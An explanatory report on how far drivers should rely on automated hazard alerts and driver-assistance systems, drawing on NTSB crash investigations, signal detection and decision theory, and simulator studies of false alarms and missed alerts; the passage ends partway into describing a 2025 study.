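# How far drivers should rely on AI hazard alerts while keeping human judgement: the evidence on driver performance

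## What are driving alerts, and who is in charge of the car?

A driving alert is a signal from a car that it has detected a hazard, or that the driver must pay attention or take control. It may be a light on the dashboard or a mirror, a chime, or a vibration in the steering wheel or seat. Other driver assistance systems brake or steer for a moment to prevent a crash, or drive the car for long stretches while a person watches. In a few cities, cars carry passengers with no driver at all. How far a person should rely on any of these systems depends on who has to watch the road, and that differs from one kind of system to the next.

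Most of this technology is now common. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when a collision is near and the driver has not braked enough. Twenty manufacturers, who make up 99% of US light-vehicle sales, promised to fit AEB together with a collision warning. By 2026 they had put AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests and rates cars. Most carmakers also sell models that steer and hold their speed while the driver supervises. Ford's version, BlueCruise, has covered a billion hands-free miles in five years by Ford's count (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, 2026).

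### From sensor to driver

A forward collision warning comes on when the car is about to run into something ahead. A lane departure warning comes on when the car drifts towards a lane marking with the turn signal off. In many cars, a blind spot warning lights a symbol on or near the side mirror while another vehicle is alongside, and may add a sound if the driver signals a turn. An attention reminder comes on when a camera detects that the driver is looking away from the road, or when a sensor in the steering column detects no steering input from the driver. A takeover request comes on when the driver needs to resume control, for instance because the car is nearing the end of the area where it can drive itself.

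The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E after two fatal crashes. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the board explains how the car's forward collision warning works. Radars behind the front bumper and a camera at the top of the windscreen monitor the road. Software combines their data and estimates how likely an object ahead is to be a hazard. If the likelihood is high enough, a symbol appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. The driver must then notice the alert, look up, find the hazard, decide whether to brake or steer, and act. If the driver does too little, automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes or adds force to a weak press of the pedal.

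The car needs more evidence to brake than to warn the driver. Radar alone can set off the warning chime for a moving object, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) requires high confidence from radar and camera together. The driver cannot switch off the warning but can switch off AEB for one trip, and it turns back on the next time the car starts.

Every such threshold is a compromise. At long range and high speed, sensors more easily mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car. A false alarm is an alert with no hazard and no reason the driver can see, such as a chime at an empty overpass. An unnecessary alarm has a visible reason, but the driver does not judge the situation dangerous, as when the car ahead is slowing to leave the road and will clearly be gone in time. Engineers can reduce both by requiring more certainty before the system reacts, but this causes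 more misses, which are hazards that trigger no alert. The weight an alert deserves therefore depends on the probability that it is true.

### Who is driving

The usual terms for how a driver and a car share the driving come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). For the person in the driver's seat, these levels amount to three arrangements, the middle one with two versions.

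| Arrangement | SAE level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives; the machine warns or brakes | 0 and 1 | Gives alerts and brakes briefly; at Level 1 it also steers or controls speed, but not both | Drive, and watch the road throughout |
| The machine drives; a person supervises | 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in unprompted |
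| The machine drives; a person stands by | 3, conditional automation | Drives and watches the road, in set conditions | Take over when asked |
| The machine drives alone | 4, driverless operation | Drives within a limited area or set conditions | Nothing |

Level 5 would extend driverless operation to all roads and conditions. No such car exists.

SAE does not assign a level to alerts or AEB because they inform the driver or intervene briefly without changing the driver's role. A car with every warning on the market can therefore be at Level 0. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. It describes the person's intended role, whatever that person is actually doing, so someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver.

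Even the most capable supervised systems leave the driver in charge for the whole drive, however rarely the driver has to intervene. With Tesla's "FSD Supervised", the driver picks a destination and the car can handle the whole journey, including junctions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) nevertheless describes the driver as a supervisor who remains responsible, monitors continuously and stands ready to intervene.

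Conditional automation is much less common than partial automation. Mueller reports that Mercedes-Benz became the first company to offer conditional automation to American buyers in the 2024 model year. But NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, describes US consumer cars as limited to driver assistance and partial automation. Driverless cars are not for sale to the public. They operate in ride-hailing, freight and delivery fleets. The best known is Waymo's, which has been in service around Phoenix since October 2020.

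### A stopped car at night

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Chevrolet approaching from behind changed lanes sharply and passed it. The next vehicle, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on and the driver's hands off the wheel, hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. NTSB investigators found no braking or steering by the Ford or its driver before the impact.

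If BlueCruise had been off, the driver would have had to see the Honda, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. A warning might have helped, with automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a backup. But Ford told the investigators that it would not expect AEB systems of this generation to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to react at high speed in the dark, so a driver who waited for the car to react might well have acted too late.

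With BlueCruise on, the car controlled the steering and speed, but the driver was still responsible for noticing the Honda. BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from traffic ahead, and above 65 mph Ford's version does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because of false alarms and the danger of braking suddenly for no reason. Few owners could have guessed this limit, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention it. The driver therefore faces a silent failure, which is an automation error that comes with no alert.

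The attention reminder was a weak safeguard. It came on only after the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, in which time a car at 74.7 mph travels about 167 metres, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. The Ford's driver had looked away repeatedly, with only minimal glances at the road. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and to overreliance on the automation. It listed two contributing causes: the Ford's inability to detect the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk.

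Under conditional automation, the car would have had to detect the Honda, and the driver would have been allowed to watch a film. The car would then have had to brake or steer round the Honda by itself, or issue a takeover request early enough for the driver to look up, understand the scene and respond. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) points out that drivers at this level must still detect certain failures of the vehicle itself.

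A driverless car has to detect hazards, decide how to respond and act, and nobody on board has any duty to help. If it cannot continue, it has to bring itself to a safe state. The US states that allow cars to run without a licensed driver inside generally require them to be able to stop on the shoulder or reach a similar minimal-risk condition.

A person in the driver's seat can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating in a way that replaces what it is doing. The Ford's driver would have overridden the system by swerving hard, and might have saved a life. But an override can also be a mistake. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (2026) reports on a Tesla that ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the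 way down.

Swerving to avoid a crash may endanger someone else. In the second crash in the NTSB's investigation, eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E on BlueCruise struck two cars stopped in the left lane. A Hyundai ahead of it had swerved round them, lost control and hit the barriers. If the Mach-E had swerved right, it would have moved towards the lane in which a Toyota was passing. Deciding who should bear such a risk is a moral choice, and ethical oversight means that a person has the authority and practical ability to judge whether the car's action is morally acceptable, and to change it. Both supervising drivers had the authority, but it is harder to say whether anyone has the ability in the seconds available. Much of the legal and philosophical debate about "meaningful human control" depends on the answer.

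### Trust, reliance and performance

Crash reports and surveys often fail to distinguish between how much drivers trust a system, how much they rely on it and how well they then drive. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is the match between that trust and what the system can do. A driver who expects BlueCruise to stop for a parked car at 75 mph trusts it too much, while one who switches off a reliable blind spot warning may trust it too little.

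Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system guide what one does. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two forms of reliance on alerts. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds. The other form is taking no precautions while no alert sounds, on the assumption that the road is safe. Meyer called this simply "reliance", but "reliance on silence" is clearer because "reliance" has a broader everyday sense. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed hazards should reduce reliance on silence.

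People only partly separate their trust in a system's warnings from their trust in its silence. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred images for a target digit, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat". Making the green cue less accurate did not change how far the students followed the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, the students gave the green cue no weight at all, although it was right 90% of the time. The groups were small, with about 15 students each, and a green light is more noticeable than the silence of a car. Still, the result suggests that false alarms can make people distrust a system even when it is quiet.

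Surveys of drivers' trust are a poor substitute for observing what they do, because trust and reliance do not always match. The two did change together when Ebinger and colleagues tested 40 people on simulated motorway drives under conditional automation, repeatedly asking them to rate their trust from 1 to 7 and recording where they looked. In heavy rain, with a car that sometimes drifted towards the lane marking and with money apparently at stake, average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8. Manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time spent looking at a video fell from 42% to 27%. But *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews cases in which people reported high trust in a machine and still chose manual control, and others in which people under heavy workload relied on a machine they said they distrusted.

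The same habit of relying on alerts can produce very good driving or very bad. In *What if it Suddenly Fails?* (2010), Mahr, Cao and colleagues had 32 people drive a simulated two-lane road and brake or change lanes for obstacles. Without alerts, drivers failed in 19.1% of the manoeuvres. With working alerts, which included some false alarms but no misses, they failed in 1.4%. At the end, two obstacles appeared without an alert, 70 metres ahead, the same distance as in the drive without assistance. Drivers failed in 70.3% of these manoeuvres, and only nine of the 32 reacted to the first obstacle.

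The drive without alerts always came first, so these drivers had more practice at avoiding obstacles by the end, yet they still did far worse. Mahr and colleagues blame over-reliance. This is an inference, since they did not measure trust or track where the drivers looked, but it is a natural one because nothing in the session had given the drivers reason to doubt that the road was clear when the system was silent. Balanced reliance means following whichever is more likely to be right, the system or one's own judgement. In that simulator, it would have meant moving promptly for each alert and watching the road just as closely between alerts.

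## How much weight should an imperfect alert get?

How much weight a driver should give an alert depends on how likely it is to be true and how much harm each possible mistake would do. An alert that is false nine times out of ten can still be worth braking for, because braking needlessly does so much less harm than a crash. Drivers can use the same reasoning to judge when to brake without an alert and when overriding the car does more harm than good.

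### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine distinguishes real events from background noise. Applied to driving, it classifies each moment as hazard or no hazard, and each response as alert or silence. An alert for a real hazard is a hit, and silence during one is a miss. An unnecessary alert counts as a false alarm, whether or not the driver can see why it sounded.

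The hit rate is the share of hazards that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe moments that do. Both depend on the system's sensitivity, which is how well its sensors and software tell hazards from harmless scenes, and on its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. A better radar can raise the hit rate and lower the false alarm rate together, whereas moving the threshold reduces either missed hazards or false alarms by increasing the other. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count this separation of sensitivity from threshold among the theory's main advantages, and add that it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two working together.

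### Why most alerts can be false

A driver who hears an alert needs to know how likely it is that a hazard is present. The hit rate gives the reverse, the likelihood of an alert when a hazard is present. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. If p is the share of moments that contain a hazard, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

chance that an alert is true = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

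Suppose that 1 moment in 1,000 contains a hazard, and that the car detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe moments. In 100,000 moments there are 100 hazards, which produce 95 alerts. The 99,900 safe moments produce another 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or 8.7%, are true. The detector is good, but safe moments outnumber hazards by 999 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

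Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied the base-rate problem to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, well before collision warnings were common. They argued that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would precede one, even though engineers already had alarms with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates.

Test results can make alerts look more reliable than they are on the road. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) presents 1,500 clips for training and testing crash predictors, half of which show a collision or near-collision. A balanced set is sensible for comparing detectors, but the detector in the example would be right in 99% of its alerts on those clips, against 8.7% on the road.

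If each moment in the example lasts one second, a hazard occurs about every 17 minutes, but serious hazards are much rarer than that on most drives. With one hazard in 100,000 moments, the share of true alerts falls to about 0.1%. People also respond less accurately when most alarms are false. In a simulator study by Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007), *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, 40 drivers ignored 98.3% of false alarms when three-quarters of all alarms were true, but only 60.7% when a quarter were.

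Silence is far more trustworthy than the alert. In the original example, the car is silent in 98,906 of the 100,000 moments, and only five of those contain a hazard. That is about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the driver takes the silence into account. Drivers who rely on silence are therefore right almost every time, which reinforces the habit.

### When a doubtful alert still deserves braking

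Suppose a missed hazard does C times as much harm as needless braking, and P is the chance that a hazard is present. The average harm is P × C from carrying on and 1 − P from braking. Braking does less harm when P × C is greater than 1 − P, which means when P is greater than 1 / (C + 1). If a missed hazard does 100 times as much harm, the driver should brake whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%.

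An alert with an 8.7% chance of being true is well above that threshold, so braking is the right response even though the alert is probably false. If the harm from one needless braking counts as one unit, ignoring every such alert would cause an average of 8.7 units of harm per alert, while always braking would cause 0.9.

The ratio of 100 is an assumption, but it could be much lower without changing the conclusion. Braking for this alert is justified as long as missing a hazard is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as braking needlessly. That might not hold with a lorry close behind, and Moura and colleagues note that sudden braking can create new risks. If hazards occur in fewer than about one in 9,500 moments, the alert alone no longer justifies braking at the 100-to-1 ratio. It may still justify looking up and lifting off the accelerator, which do much less harm than braking hard if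 the alert is false.

Engineers face the same calculation when they set the alert threshold. The table shows one detector at three settings, with the same base rate as before. It assumes that the detector's evidence follows one bell curve for hazards and another of equal width for safe scenes, and that the driver brakes at every alert and at no other time. In the last column, a miss counts as 100 and a needless braking as 1.

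| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Alerts that are true | Misses per 100,000 moments | False alarms per 100,000 moments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 1.9% | 1 | 4,995 | about 5,100 |
| 1% | 95% | 8.7% | 5 | 999 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 45% | 19 | 100 | about 2,000 |

The strictest setting gives by far the most believable alerts, but it performs worse overall than the middle one because it misses nearly four times as many hazards. The ranking could change if drivers stopped responding, so a system that is ideal for drivers who obey every alert may be a poor one for those who have learned to ignore them. In the MIT thesis *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones (2007) counts lost trust among the harms of a needless alert.

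### Early alerts or accurate ones

The threshold also determines how early an alert comes. In Jones's example of a stopped object on a highway, a driver at 60 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs 4.9 seconds and roughly 86 metres to stop. Every extra second spent working out what the alert means adds 27 metres. Swerving takes 2.6 seconds and about 70 metres, if there is room.

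An earlier alert gives the driver more time, but the system has to predict further ahead, and more can change in the meantime. Jones gives the example of an object beside a bend. For a fraction of a second the car points straight at it, and a simple algorithm would calculate a collision, even though the driver is already steering past it.

Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, measured how quickly accuracy falls as a model predicts crashes further ahead. They trained a video model to produce a risk score that rises as a crash approaches, and tested it on 800 dashcam videos. The table shows the average share of upcoming crashes it detected with its false alarm rate limited to 10% or 1%.

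| Time before the crash | Detected, false alarms up to 10% | Detected, false alarms up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At impact | 88.7% | 72.1% |
| 0.5 seconds | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 second | 46.5% | 10.6% |
| 1.5 seconds | 20.1% | 2.5% |

Jones puts a driver's response time at 1.5 seconds, so an alert half a second before impact comes too late for the driver to use. Because these predictions become dependable only that close to impact, they are useful mainly for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which still has time to at least reduce the speed of the impact.

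Some older systems seemed to do much better, averaging more than three seconds of warning. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, traced this to the scoring method. If a system sounded an alarm on a safe stretch of road and an unrelated crash followed, the old method counted the false alarm as an early warning. Zhao and colleagues counted only alarms that came after the first visible sign of trouble. In their larger set of videos, that sign appeared an average of 1.86 seconds before the crash, so even a perfect system could not average a longer warning.

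Much of the limit therefore comes from how late a danger becomes recognisable on the road. Moura and colleagues had ten people mark when an attentive driver could first recognise the danger in each clip, and the average was 1.6 seconds before the event. *BADAS* (2025), which presents a model trained on real dashcam collisions, reports average warnings of three to five seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile unless some of the warnings came before a driver could have recognised any danger.

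Better software still helps within these limits. In the *BADAS* tests, a forward collision warning built on fixed rules produced too many false alarms in dense traffic. It scored 0.58 for average precision, a measure that rewards finding crashes without raising false alarms, against 0.86 for the trained model. *FLaRA* (2026) describes a system that predicts how the scene will develop, and its advantage over BADAS grew from 1.3 points at half a second ahead to 5.4 points at 1.5 seconds. Both systems did worse the further ahead they predicted. These figures all come from video alone. A car with radar can measure how fast it is closing on a queue of traffic, and may be able to warn of the queue much earlier than of a car that suddenly cuts across.

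Jones's solution was to give two alerts, a quiet one early and an urgent one late, and to show the driver where the hazard was. In a simulator, drivers who had this arrangement avoided hazards more effectively than drivers who got only the late alert. More frequent errors are acceptable in the quiet alert because drivers need to do so little in response.

### What the driver's own look adds

A driver who looks at the road has a second source of evidence, with its own hit rate and false alarm rate. The easiest way to combine it with the car's evidence is to use odds, the ratio of hazards to safe moments. When the car gives no alert, the odds of a hazard are 5 to 98,901. If the driver then thinks there is a hazard, those odds rise by a factor equal to the driver's hit rate divided by the driver's false alarm rate.

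A poor glance might pick up 90% of hazards but also suggest one in 5% of safe moments. Seeing a hazard in such a glance multiplies the odds that it is real by 90 / 5, or 18. This raises the chance of a hazard from 0.005% to 0.09%, well below the 1% at which braking is worthwhile. A careful look that picks up 99% of hazards, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, multiplies the odds by 990. The chance of a hazard is then 4.8%, so the driver should brake even though the car has given no alert.

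| The car | The driver's look | Chance of a hazard | Brake, at a 100-to-1 cost ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | 0.005% | No |
| Silent | Poor glance suggests a hazard | 0.09% | No |
| Silent | Careful look suggests a hazard | 4.8% | Yes |
| Alert | None | 8.7% | Yes |
| Alert | Poor glance finds nothing | 0.99% | Borderline |
| Alert | Careful look finds nothing | 0.1% | No |

Braking when the car has given no alert is justified only if what the driver sees is about 198 times as likely when there is a hazard as when there is none. For a driver who spots 99% of hazards, that means falsely suspecting one in no more than about 0.5% of safe moments. A clear view of a stopped lorry in daylight easily meets that standard. A dark shape at the edge of vision is too weak a sign to justify braking, but it is a good reason to look again.

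The table doesn't include the time it takes to check an alert carefully. At 60 mph, a driver who spends one second checking before touching the brake travels 27 metres that may be needed for stopping. Easing off the accelerator while checking avoids much of that loss and has little downside if the road is clear.

The alert threshold that works best for the car alone may not be the best for car and driver together, because the driver can check alerts. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used a mathematical model of an operator who investigates when an automatic monitor raises an alarm. Designers usually set the monitor to give the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. In the model, that setting did not give the best joint performance, which depended heavily on how the operator dealt with alarms and how busy they were. A driver with attention to spare can screen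 out many false alarms, but in heavy traffic each one takes attention away from something else.

A plain chime also loses information, because it sounds the same whether the evidence barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that indicated how likely a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal". The graded alarms could improve performance on both tasks and did not necessarily demand more attention. Such an alarm lets the driver start from a different probability each time, instead of treating every chime as an 8.7% chance.

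### When fog blinds both

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that driver and car err independently. This means the driver is no more likely to miss a hazard when the car misses it, or to suspect one on a clear road when the car gives a false alarm. Fog and darkness break this assumption because they affect eyes and cameras at the same time.

Suppose that a tenth of all hazards occur in fog. In clear air neither the driver nor the car misses anything, but in fog the car misses half the hazards and the driver misses a tenth. Their overall hit rates are then 95% for the car and 99% for the driver, as before. If their errors were independent, both would miss 5% × 1% of hazards, or 1 in 2,000. They actually both miss 10% × 50% × 10%, or 1 in 200, which is ten times as many, because all their misses happen in fog.

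Fog also makes people see hazards that are not there. If it makes a careful look only as accurate as the poor glance, with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, then a hazard the driver suspects while the car is silent has a 0.9% chance of being real. A driver who kept using the figures for a careful look would estimate 4.8%. The 0.9% is still higher than the 0.09% in the table, because the car misses half the hazards in fog, so its silence is weaker evidence that the road is clear. Since both the driver and the car are less reliable in fog, the sensible response is to slow down before any hazard appears.

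Real detector failures fit this pattern. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that their model failed mainly in poor visibility, such as snow or strong sunlight from ahead, which also dazzles drivers. On Interstate 10 in San Antonio, the darkness that limited the Ford's automatic braking would also have made the stopped Honda harder for an attentive driver to see.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how shared information affects people working with an automatic alarm to detect abnormal states. The person and the alarm used the same information, partly different information or entirely separate information. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair was at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, a condition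 Elvers and Elrif thought was probably closer to real life.

A sensor's value to the driver therefore depends on which situations cause its errors as well as on how many it makes. A radar that works in fog may help an attentive driver more than a camera that has a better average score but fails whenever the driver does. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* similarly concludes that a person and a decision aid should work as a team only when their abilities complement each other.

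### When an override helps

A driver's overrides can also be judged by their results. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate their effect when each decision has one right and one wrong option. Overriding a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision, overriding a right one removes one, and following the machine changes nothing. The final accuracy is therefore the machine's accuracy plus correct overrides minus wrong ones, each counted as a share of all decisions.

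Let r be the share of all cases that the person overrides, and q the share of those overrides that are right. The gain over always following the machine is r × q − r × (1 − q), which simplifies to:

gain = r × (2q − 1)

Overrides help when more than half of them are correct and hurt when fewer than half are. Schoeffer and colleagues use the example of a machine that is right in seven cases out of ten. If a person overrides it three times and is right twice, the total number of correct decisions rises to eight. If the person is right only once, it falls to six. Overriding the machine every time leaves only three correct decisions.

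People who override at random will be right only as often as the machine is wrong, which is 30% of the time with this machine and 1% with one that is 99% accurate. As the machine improves, people have to be more selective about when they override it to avoid lowering accuracy. They also have less room to improve accuracy, because the gain from overriding can't exceed the machine's error rate.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports evidence from outside driving. In its face-matching experiments, most participants became more accurate with help from a face recognition system, but the average participant's interventions tended to make the pair less accurate than the system alone. Comparing the pairs only with unaided people would have missed this loss of accuracy.

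*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two sources of loss when people use a machine's advice. They may follow it too often or too seldom, or they may be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. A driver with the first problem needs to change how often they defer to the car. A driver with the second needs a better view of the road or better information from the car, which being told to trust it more or less won't provide. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement between person and machine reveals little about reliance. For example, a driver who brakes just as the chime sounds may have been about to brake anyway.

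The formula assumes that drivers have only two options and that all errors are equally harmful. Drivers often have more than two options, and replacing one wrong action with another gains nothing, as when a driver steers away from a stopped car and into a passing one. Missing a hazard can also do far more harm than braking needlessly. If it does 100 times as much, a driver who brakes without an alert needs to be right only about 1% of the time to reduce the expected harm, while one who cancels the car's braking because the road looks clear needs to be right more than 99% of the time.

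## How do drivers respond when alerts prove wrong?

Drivers rarely know how often their car's alerts are right, so they judge by what follows each one. False alarms tend to make drivers slower or less willing to act on later alerts, including true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and its strength depends on how the alert sounds and whether drivers can see what triggered it. When the system misses a hazard, the immediate harm is greater than from a false alarm, because a driver who relies on the system for a warning brakes late, but misses can also teach drivers to watch the road.

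### False alarms and missing alarms

Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, compared the two kinds of error in a driving simulator. Each driver followed another car at 80 km/h on a straight motorway, in 15 trials of about three minutes. The car ahead braked sharply once per trial, at an unpredictable moment. The alarm sounded when the gap became too short for the driver to stop. The minimum safe gap was the distance the driver would cover in one second of reaction time, plus the driver's braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car ahead. With both cars at 80 km/h, the braking distances cancel, leaving about 22 metres.

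Eight people took part in the false alarm experiment. The alarm worked correctly for six trials, gave false alarms in the next three, and worked correctly again for the last six, which took about 18 minutes. Drivers reacted more slowly to the alarm in the three faulty trials, and they were still slower in the last six than in the first six. Their trust, rated on a ten-point scale, also fell and did not recover.

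In the other experiment, with nine new drivers, the alarm stayed silent in trials seven to nine although the car ahead braked as usual. The drivers braked later in these trials than at the end of the session, when they drove with no warning system. Those who had trusted the system most tended to have the longest delays, with one exception. Missing alarms also reduced trust more than false alarms did.

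With so few drivers, these results are only suggestive. The statistical tests also appear to treat repeated trials by the same driver as independent, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. The drive without a system came last, so practice may explain some of the faster braking. But practice cannot fully explain it, because Mahr and colleagues found a similar effect with the drives in the opposite order.

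Drivers' responses to false alarms also depend on how early they are used to being warned. A later simulator study by Abe and Richardson (2005), in *The Human Factors of Forward Collision Warning Systems*, found that drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false alarm, while those used to late alarms were reluctant to respond. A missing alarm made no difference to drivers used to late alarms. A likely reason is that drivers have often judged the situation for themselves by the time a late alarm sounds.

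### When drivers can see the reason

An unnecessary alarm may do less damage than a false alarm because the driver can see what caused it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 drivers on simulated town roads with a 35 mph limit. Every driver met five dangerous events and 12 harmless ones, such as a parking car straightening up or a large vehicle drifting briefly into the lane. The drivers were in four groups of 16:

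- Drivers with the accurate system heard an alarm only for the five dangerous events.
- Drivers with unnecessary alarms also heard one for each harmless event.
- Drivers with false alarms heard the 12 extra alarms 100 metres before or after the harmless events, so the alarms seemed to come from nowhere.
- The remaining drivers had no alarms.

Drivers responded differently to the two faulty systems, although both were right in 5 of their 17 alarms (29%) and so count as equally good under signal detection theory. Drivers braked at 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by an average of 3.35 metres per second, compared with 35% and 0.23 metres per second for the false alarms. Part of this gap comes from the events that set off the unnecessary alarms, since a car edging into the lane is a reason to brake with or without an alarm. But drivers who got an alarm for these events also braked more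 often than the groups who met the same events without one.

Drivers' responses to true alarms are the more important test, and they differed by type of system. In the four dangerous events that developed gradually, drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had experienced false alarms slowed less and swerved more, much like drivers with no alarms. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms. Leaving aside the other factors in the analysis, the type of system accounted for 35% of the variation in how much drivers slowed and 20% of the variation in trust.

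Even the false alarm system had some value for distracted drivers. Half of each group searched for phrases on a touchscreen while driving. Among these drivers, those with any of the three systems took their foot off the accelerator sooner than those without alarms.

Lees and Lee acknowledge that, with such small groups, their experiment could detect only large effects. No system made a significant difference in the fifth dangerous event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out. The alarms were also far more frequent than on real roads. Drivers with the faulty systems heard 17 in about 27 minutes, roughly one per mile, compared with about one per 100 miles for 66 drivers in a US field test that Lees and Lee cite.

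Other studies give a less favourable picture of unnecessary alarms. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, describes alarms that were correct by the system's rules but produced little or no response from drivers. In a 2001 simulator study by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin, unnecessary alarms reduced compliance just as false alarms did. Seeing the reason for an alert helps drivers understand it, but they may still get tired of hearing it.

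### Why sound may matter

Because these results conflicted, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) tested both kinds of alarm again in *Cooperative warning systems*. Their 80 drivers spent about 45 minutes in a simulated city, where a car, cyclist or pedestrian came out from behind parked cars or oncoming traffic 12 times. The alerts simulated a system that receives radio reports of hidden road users from other vehicles or roadside sensors. They appeared on the windscreen two seconds before the driver would have to brake hard, and showed where the danger was coming from. Half of the drivers with alerts also heard an unobtrusive tone.

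Twenty drivers had no alerts, and the other 60 formed six groups of ten. The reliable system gave only the 12 true alerts. Each faulty system added either eight false alarms or eight unnecessary ones, so 60% of its alerts were true. No system missed a hazard. The researchers counted a near miss whenever a driver came within one second of reaching the other road user. Drivers without alerts had a near miss in 78% of the conflicts. The table gives the rates for the other groups.

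| System | Picture and tone | Picture only |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 12% | 6% |
| 60% true, with false alarms | 19% | 9% |
| 60% true, with unnecessary alarms | 1% | 16% |

All six systems prevented most near misses. The reliable system cut the near-miss rate from 78% to 12%, and false alarms with a tone raised it only to 19%. Drivers also braked about 0.9 seconds earlier with this faulty system than with no alerts. A 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon concluded that warning systems stop being useful below about 70% reliability, give or take 14 percentage points. The 60% reliable systems fall within that margin, and the drivers had no other way to detect a road user they couldn't yet see.

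Naujoks and colleagues conclude that the cry-wolf effect occurred only with sound. False alarms made drivers brake later when the alert included a tone, but had no significant effect when it was only a picture. Citing earlier work, they suggest that drivers forgive an error more easily if the alert is less urgent. When the system was reliable, drivers braked earlier with the tone than with the picture alone, but false alarms removed that advantage.

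The evidence for a difference between sound and picture is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The combined effect of sound and reliability on when drivers began to brake fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect on near misses was significant (p = 0.012), but those figures are erratic. With the picture alone, unnecessary alarms raised near misses from 6% to 16%. The analysis found no significant effect there, although that rise is larger than the one from 12% to 19% that is treated as the cry-wolf effect.

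The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper reports that false alarms with a tone multiplied the odds of a near miss by 4.38, but the raw counts (23 near misses in 119 conflicts against 14 in 120) give a multiple of only about 1.8. The larger number probably applies to just one of the four traffic situations, because of how the statistical model was built.

### What drivers learn from misses

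Because none of these systems missed a hazard, their drivers had no reason to doubt that the road was clear when no alert came. *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) compared misses with false alarms in a self-driving car. The 60 participants were 20 to 30 years old and had never used automated driving. When an obstacle appeared, the car was supposed to issue a takeover request, and the driver had to take control and change lanes. Half of the participants also had a second task, finding a single Q among 99 Os on a tablet.

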